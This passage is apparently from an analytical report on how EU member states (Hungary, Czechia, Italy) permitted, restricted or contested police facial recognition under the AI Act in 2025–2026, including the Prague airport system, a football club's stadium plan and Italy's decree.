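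In March 2025, before any of these letters, a Commission spokesperson told Zsiros that the legality of Hungary's plans would depend on whether the police used facial recognition in real time or after the event. This describes the Act accurately, and Hungary's best defence depends on the same distinction, but the spokesperson did not say which kind of use the new law involved. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who had steered the Act through Parliament, told Zsiros that using biometric cameras to identify peaceful protesters was illegal, and that Hungary would be "the first big test".

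In May 2025, 17 member states, including Germany, France and Austria, also asked the Commission to make full use of its powers if Hungary did not change course. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ+ surveillance* reported the request and that the Commission was examining the plan under the AI Act. Hungary's minister for EU affairs, János Bóka, replied that "there is no such thing in Hungary as a Pride ban".

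The Commission does not seem to have announced any result of that examination. EDRi was still complaining of the Commission's "ongoing silence" in its annual report, published in 2026. "Silence" is a slight exaggeration, given the spokesperson's answer. But the Commission had identified the question on which legality depended, and was far better placed than any campaign group to get an answer from Hungary.

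### Budapest and Pécs

The police banned Budapest Pride, but it went ahead on 28 June 2025 as a cultural event for which the municipality took full responsibility. The organisers put the crowd at 350,000 to 400,000, according to Népszava's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026). EDRi calls it "a significant achievement in itself" that the march took place. Most of the credit should go to the municipality and to the people who turned up despite the threat of a fine, and it is hard to say whether the letters to Brussels made any difference.

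Pécs Pride had no such protection. It took place on 4 October as an ordinary assembly, so it was the first event to fall fully under the new laws, as ECNL explains in EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025). The police banned it, and the Kúria, Hungary's highest court, upheld the ban. People marched anyway, each committing an infraction under Hungarian law.

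It is not publicly known whether the police used facial recognition at either march. ECNL had thought it likely at Pécs, but its account from 16 October describes no instance. EDRi's annual report does not describe one either, although it mentions contesting "the use of facial recognition" at both events. Without a documented search, no one can say whether an officer identified a marcher within minutes, days later or not at all.

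### A new government and the old rules

In February 2026, prosecutors charged the organisers of both marches. Péter Magyar's Tisza party then won 141 of the 199 seats in the 12 April election, ending Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power. Magyar took office on 9 May, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 4 June, according to Wahl's chronology in *Hungary* (2026).

On 21 April, between the election and the change of government, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-769/22 that the 2021 law breached EU law. Wahl reports that the Court found breaches of the rules on services, the GDPR and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. For the first time, it also found that a member state had breached Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists the EU's founding values. The judgment undermines the ban on Pride because the ban relies on the 2021 provisions, but the case was not about facial recognition,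 and the judgment does not affect the power to use it on jaywalkers.

Magyar was in no hurry to change the assembly rules. In RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026), broadcast on 9 June, he said that the police could have allowed the 2025 march under the existing law, and that his government would amend the law if professional or civil society groups thought this necessary.

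On 18 June, HCLU, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, Amnesty International Hungary and three other organisations asked the government and Parliament to repeal the ban on Pride in section 13/A of the Assembly Act, along with the penalties for taking part. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reports that they also wanted the facial recognition statute restored to its earlier wording, followed by a public consultation on how serious an offence must be to justify using the technology.

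This demand is more modest than EDRi's. The earlier wording already allowed facial recognition for infractions that carried a custodial sentence, and consulting on the threshold implies that some uses will continue. EDRi co-initiated a petition for a comprehensive ban on biometric recognition in public spaces. In announcing the petition, AlgorithmWatch warned that developments in Hungary could have a "snowball effect". The two positions are compatible if the Hungarian groups were asking for what they could get quickly.

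The police did not ban the 2026 march, held on 27 June, although the law that would have let them do so was still in force. On 13 October, Parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the 2021 law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). The new wording targets material that could "seriously impair" a child's development. Section 13/A has therefore probably lost most of its effect on Pride, even if it remains law.

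The facial recognition rules appear to have survived. *Elfogadták az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (Benics, 2026) describes the October law as dealing with pornography, the sexual exploitation and abuse of children, grooming and other harmful content, and mentions no change to facial recognition. No court seems to have ruled on whether the rules breach the AI Act. If they are still in force, the police can submit a picture of someone who dropped litter and receive five possible matches, and Hungarian law does not require them to wait until that person has left the scene. Magyar's party has more than enough seats to repeal the rules.

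## 2025 and 2026: what other member states permitted or stopped

Unlike Hungary, Czechia passed a law authorising real-time RBI. Czech police had used live facial recognition at Prague's Václav Havel Airport since 2018. They switched it off on 1 August 2025, and by May 2026 they were using it again with a judge's permission.

### Why the Prague cameras went off

The airport system converted the faces of people passing through into numbers and compared them with a police database of wanted and missing persons. Iuridicum Remedium (IuRe), a Czech digital rights organisation and EDRi member, objected to it in 2021, as it recounts in EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras*. Its lawyers argued that police could process biometric data only if a special law explicitly allowed it, and they complained to the Czech Office for Personal Data Protection. The Office's inspection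 took almost four years. IuRe obtained the findings through a freedom of information request in summer 2025, and they supported its complaint.

By then the police were also in breach of the AI Act, whose prohibitions had applied since 2 February 2025. IuRe points out that no court had approved the airport system, although the Act requires it. A court could not have approved the system even if the police had asked, because the Act's exceptions are available only in member states that have passed a law authorising them, and Czechia had not.

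The police gave a different reason for stopping. According to Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules*, they cited changes to Czech law that would require a presiding judge to authorise any future use. Those changes took effect on the day of the shutdown. The police had therefore kept the cameras on during six months of outright prohibition, then turned them off when the new law made such systems legal, because they did not yet have the permit it required.

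This makes it hard to say who deserves the credit. In *Kamer analyzujících obličeje v Česku přibývá*, written for IuRe, Trojánek (2026) says the group's activity and criticism led to the shutdown, which he calls temporary. IuRe's complaint did produce an official finding, and Czechia would probably not have involved a judge without the AI Act. But the police had ignored both the ban and IuRe's warnings for half a year.

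### The rules IuRe opposed

The authorising law began as an Interior Ministry bill, which the Czech government adopted in September 2024. Trojánek (2024) set out IuRe's objections the following month in *Biometric surveillance in the Czech Republic*. The ministry had not originally planned to limit the bill to airports, and did so only after comments from civil society. The government had also cut the storage period for data on unrecognised passengers from 90 days to 30. IuRe's main complaint was that a court could approve "predefined categories of persons" instead of individuals, so virtually anyone could end up in the database.

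Parliament passed the law on 11 June 2025. The published text, *Zákon č. 230/2025 Sb* (Sbírka zákonů, 2025), keeps the airport limit, approves people by category, and restores the 90-day storage period.

The law allows an "isolated system", meaning real-time RBI in a fixed area of an international airport. The police need written permission from a presiding judge of the High Court, who approves the area, the period and the categories of people to look for. The permission lasts up to 12 months, and the judge can renew it any number of times. The police then put individuals on the watch-list themselves. Within 24 hours they must notify a supervisor named in their application, and they must remove anyone the supervisor objects to.

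The police may list someone suspected or convicted of an offence that is in the Act's Annex II and meets its four-year sentence threshold, but only if they already have legal grounds to detain that person. They may also list people they are officially searching for whose life or health may be in danger. IuRe had feared that virtually anyone could be listed, and these rules are somewhat narrower than that.

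One category in the Czech law goes further than it should. The police may list a person suspected of some other offence if there is a reasonable fear that he will injure or kill someone by completing or repeating it. The AI Act's exception for suspects does not cover him, because his offence is not in Annex II. Czechia would have to rely on the exception for threats to life, which requires a specific, substantial and imminent threat. Another paragraph of the Czech law repeats that requirement, so a court could read the category narrowly, but an officer deciding whom to add to the list might read it more broadly.

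IuRe's point about individual approval is stronger, because the Act requires approval for each use. A year of continuous scanning for a changing list of names is hard to describe as a single use, and a judge who never sees the names cannot check whether each search is necessary. The Czech government can answer that approving a category is one way of limiting whom the police look for. The Czech law does require individual approval for people outside the categories. The police must identify the person and give reasons, and the judge decides within 72 hours. In urgent cases the police may start at once and apply within 24 hours. Parliament evidently thought that judges could handle individual requests.

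The storage rule affects far more people than the watch-list because it also covers passengers whom nobody is looking for. The police keep the biometric data generated by the cameras for 90 days, along with the time and the camera used, which creates a record of passengers' faces and movements. The police can consult this record only in criminal proceedings for an Annex II offence, with a judge's prior permission, and must inform the data protection office within 72 hours.

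### The High Court's permission

The High Court in Prague received the police's application in December 2025 and approved it by the end of the year. EPRAVO.CZ's *Povolení kamerového systému s identifikací osob na letišti* (2026), a commentary by two lawyers, explains that the system covers one zone beyond the security or border checks and another that includes the arrivals and departures halls, which anyone can enter.

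According to danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court*, the court accepted that the system seriously interferes with privacy and can make people feel constantly watched, but found it proportionate. This was partly because the cameras are placed only at busy tactical points and not in rest or shopping areas. A person also reviews every match. The court thought that ordinary cameras and border controls could not identify people as quickly or accurately, and that more physical checks would be more intrusive.

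Some of this is persuasive, since an airport is a sensible place to look for fugitives and, according to EPRAVO.CZ, the system can recognise suspects travelling on altered documents, whom a passport check might miss. The court was less convincing when it described the system as targeted detection rather than blanket recognition. The watch-list is targeted, but the cameras process the face of everyone who walks past, which is EDRi's basic objection to real-time RBI.

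The court also had little help in testing the police's case, because the Czech law makes the applicant the only party. IuRe could not put its arguments to the judge, and nobody can appeal. The court regarded the time limit on the permission as a key safeguard but withheld its length on security grounds, so the public cannot easily tell when the police will have to apply again.

The system identified 155 fugitives from 2019 until the shutdown, including people suspected of serious crimes, according to passport.news' *Prague Airport Halts Facial Recognition System*. That record, about two a month, is the police's best evidence, but it would be more useful if they also published how many of the 155 they would have caught at passport control anyway, and how many innocent passengers the system flagged.

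Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026) reported in February that the police were preparing to restart the system. IuRe's Jan Vobořil warned that someone could misuse the stored facial data if security failed, and thought it very likely that the airport rules would spread to other public spaces. IuRe reported in EDRi's *A push back to Czech football club‘s plan to install facial recognition* (2026) that the cameras were back on by 28 May.

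### From the airport to the stadium

Vobořil's prediction was soon tested. On 9 May 2026, hundreds of Slavia Prague fans stormed the pitch during the derby against Sparta, and some threw flares into the Sparta section. Slavia's president, Jaroslav Tvrdík, said the club already had facial recognition cameras, which had cost 16 million crowns. He said the club's owner wanted to turn them on despite the law, and that the club would pay any fines.

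IuRe's lawyers argued publicly that this would be illegal. Fans of several clubs unfurled banners against it, which IuRe describes as the first Czech opposition to biometric surveillance to reach far beyond digital rights groups. By 17 May, after a long meeting at the data protection office, Tvrdík had dropped the plan. He said he had been warned of possible prison sentences and fines in the hundreds of millions of crowns.

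Tvrdík named the AI Act as the main obstacle, though the GDPR was probably the more direct one. Slavia planned to identify the offenders on its own initiative and not for the police, so the Act's ban would not have covered it. According to EDRi, several Czech politicians in government want a law that permits or even requires facial recognition at stadiums. If police ran the cameras in real time, the Act would allow it only under its three exceptions, and few football offences would qualify.

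The Czech police also have a tool for post RBI that the airport law does not regulate. It compares pictures of unknown people with about 20 million photographs from identity cards and passports. The police say its uses include identifying the dead, while IuRe warns that it could also identify demonstrators. EDRi reports that the data protection office found that the system lacked a sufficient legal basis. This supports the argument that post RBI can already be unlawful under the Law Enforcement Directive, but the finding did not lead the police to stop using the system.

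### Italy's draft

Italy's government wanted wider powers than Czechia's. Cimmarusti's *Security with AI* describes a plan to use facial recognition in stadiums, at major events and in preventive policing, as well as after a crime. The cabinet first approved the plan on 10 June 2026, as a draft decree under a 2025 law on AI, and sent it to Parliament for an opinion.

Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the draft would let police use biometric data in urgent cases after notifying a public prosecutor, even if only verbally. The urgent cases were terrorism, threats to life or safety, missing or abducted people, trafficking and sexual exploitation. These purposes largely match the Act's first two exceptions, so the problem was the procedure. The Act requires a request to a court or independent authority within 24 hours. It isn't clear that a phone call to a prosecutor meets that requirement, and a call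 leaves little for anyone to check later.

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Prokuratuur* (2021) that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise police access to phone records. The Court is unlikely to be less strict about scanning faces in a crowd, so replying that Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary would probably not have helped the government.

The draft also allowed preventive use of CCTV to investigate a suspect's conduct, with judicial authorisation. This goes further than the Act permits unless the suspected offence is listed in Annex II and carries a long enough sentence, or there is an imminent threat. Finally, the draft dealt with the biometric data of everyone entering the area of certain public events.

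The draft had critics in Italy too. Francesco Paolo Micozzi, a lawyer who gave evidence to the Chamber of Deputies in July, argued in *Relazione per l'audizione* (2026) that the draft did not fully meet the criteria in the 2025 law that authorised it. Italy's Constitutional Court can strike down a decree that departs from its authorising law.

### What changed after the Commission's warning

The Commission warned Italy about the draft in July, and the plan also divided the governing coalition. Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, describes a week of friction between Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party, Fratelli d'Italia, and its partner Forza Italia, and resistance from the opposition. The cabinet approved a revised text on 4 August.

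Vinciguerra reports that the basic structure survived, with more safeguards. Both a prosecutor and a judge must now vet the use of facial recognition. The police may not build a permanent biometric archive, and the data protection authority has a stronger role. The government also narrowed the use of facial recognition after a crime. According to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026), police must delete images after seven days.

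The judge's involvement is the most important change because it answers the objection about the prosecutor's independence. The Commission also acted much earlier than it had over Hungary. Its warning at the drafting stage coincided with real changes, while three letters about Hungary had achieved less, but the Commission's influence is hard to separate from Forza Italia's.

Article 8 of the decree, which governs real-time RBI, may leave a gap. Police must delete data they collect without the required authorisation, but Article 8(8) exempts data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". Il Sole 24 Ore found no clear explanation of that other legal basis in the version approved in August. The exception is harmless if it lets police keep ordinary CCTV footage they were entitled to record anyway. It would conflict with the Act if police used it to keep the facial data or the matches, because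 the Act requires them to delete all data and results after a refusal. The Act would prevail over the decree, but someone would first have to discover that the police had kept the data.

Article 10 deals with retrospective recognition, where the seven-day period matters most. Suppose police store the faces of fans entering a stadium at 8 p.m., and one of them throws a flare at 8.40 p.m. If officers search the stored faces at half-time, the fan is probably still in his seat. That search is real-time RBI under the Commission's test, which is whether the person has left, and throwing a flare is not an Annex II offence unless it causes serious injury. If officers wait until the next morning, the search is post RBI. They lose little by waiting, because the storage period gives them plenty of time.

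Seven days is far shorter than the 90 that Czechia allows, and requiring a judge's approval is stricter than the Act's rules on post RBI. But the police would still collect the faces of thousands of people in case one of them committed an offence. The Law Enforcement Directive requires this to be strictly necessary, and whether it is may depend on the event. It would be easier to justify at a match with a history of violence than at a concert.

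### When the Italian decree took effect

Reports differ on when Italy's rules became law because several outlets treated a cabinet vote as the final step. After the first vote in June, italynews.online wrote that Italy had "passed legislation", although Parliament had not yet seen the draft. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reported the approval of 4 August, which was the cabinet's final decision but did not bring the decree into force.

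Italy's Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, published in the official gazette on 15 September, takes effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). It allows real-time RBI in specified cases with judicial authorisation, and repeats the Act's ban on building biometric databases by untargeted scraping.

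By October, Italian police had the legal power to use real-time RBI, but they must meet the Act's conditions for each use. No use under the decree seems to have become public by then.

### The governments' case and EDRi's reply

Interior Minister Matteo Piantedosi promised no blanket "Big Brother" surveillance. italynews.online also quotes him as saying that AI is "a support tool, not an automated policeman" and that humans will always make the final decisions. Human review should reduce wrongful arrests, and the High Court in Prague also gave weight to it. But this review happens after the system has produced a match, so it doesn't protect the people whose faces the cameras have already scanned.

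EDRi does not seem to have published a position on the final Italian decree. Its general reply is in Jakubowska's 2024 guide, which objects to scanning everybody in order to find one person. That objection is strongest against routine surveillance, such as a year of scanning at an airport or the storage of every fan's face. It is much harder to defend when police are looking for an abducted child and have good reason to think she is in a particular station. Thousands of travellers would lose some privacy for a few hours, and the child might be saved. Someone can reasonably accept that search and still reject the Czech and Italian rules.

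Governments tend to defend these powers with the rarest cases. Missing people and terrorist attacks feature prominently in both laws, but the only figure from Prague is a count of fugitives. That count supports the narrower claim that the technology helps to catch wanted people at a border. If police want to show that real-time RBI also finds missing children or prevents attacks, they could publish those results separately.

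### No national ban

No member state seems to have adopted the full ban that Jakubowska drafted. Even in Germany, where she had expected a receptive audience, the state of Hesse amended its police law in December 2024 to allow real-time RBI. Police in Frankfurt began using it near the main station in July 2025.

Lawmakers have not followed much of her fallback advice either. The Czech law keeps all three exceptions, including the one for foreseeable terrorist attacks, as well as the four-year threshold and an urgency procedure. But only a judge can give permission, as she advised. The restriction to airports, which came from civil society's comments on the bill, goes further than the Act requires. It achieves less than a ban would, but until Parliament changes the law, it keeps Czech police from using live facial recognition in stadiums and city squares.
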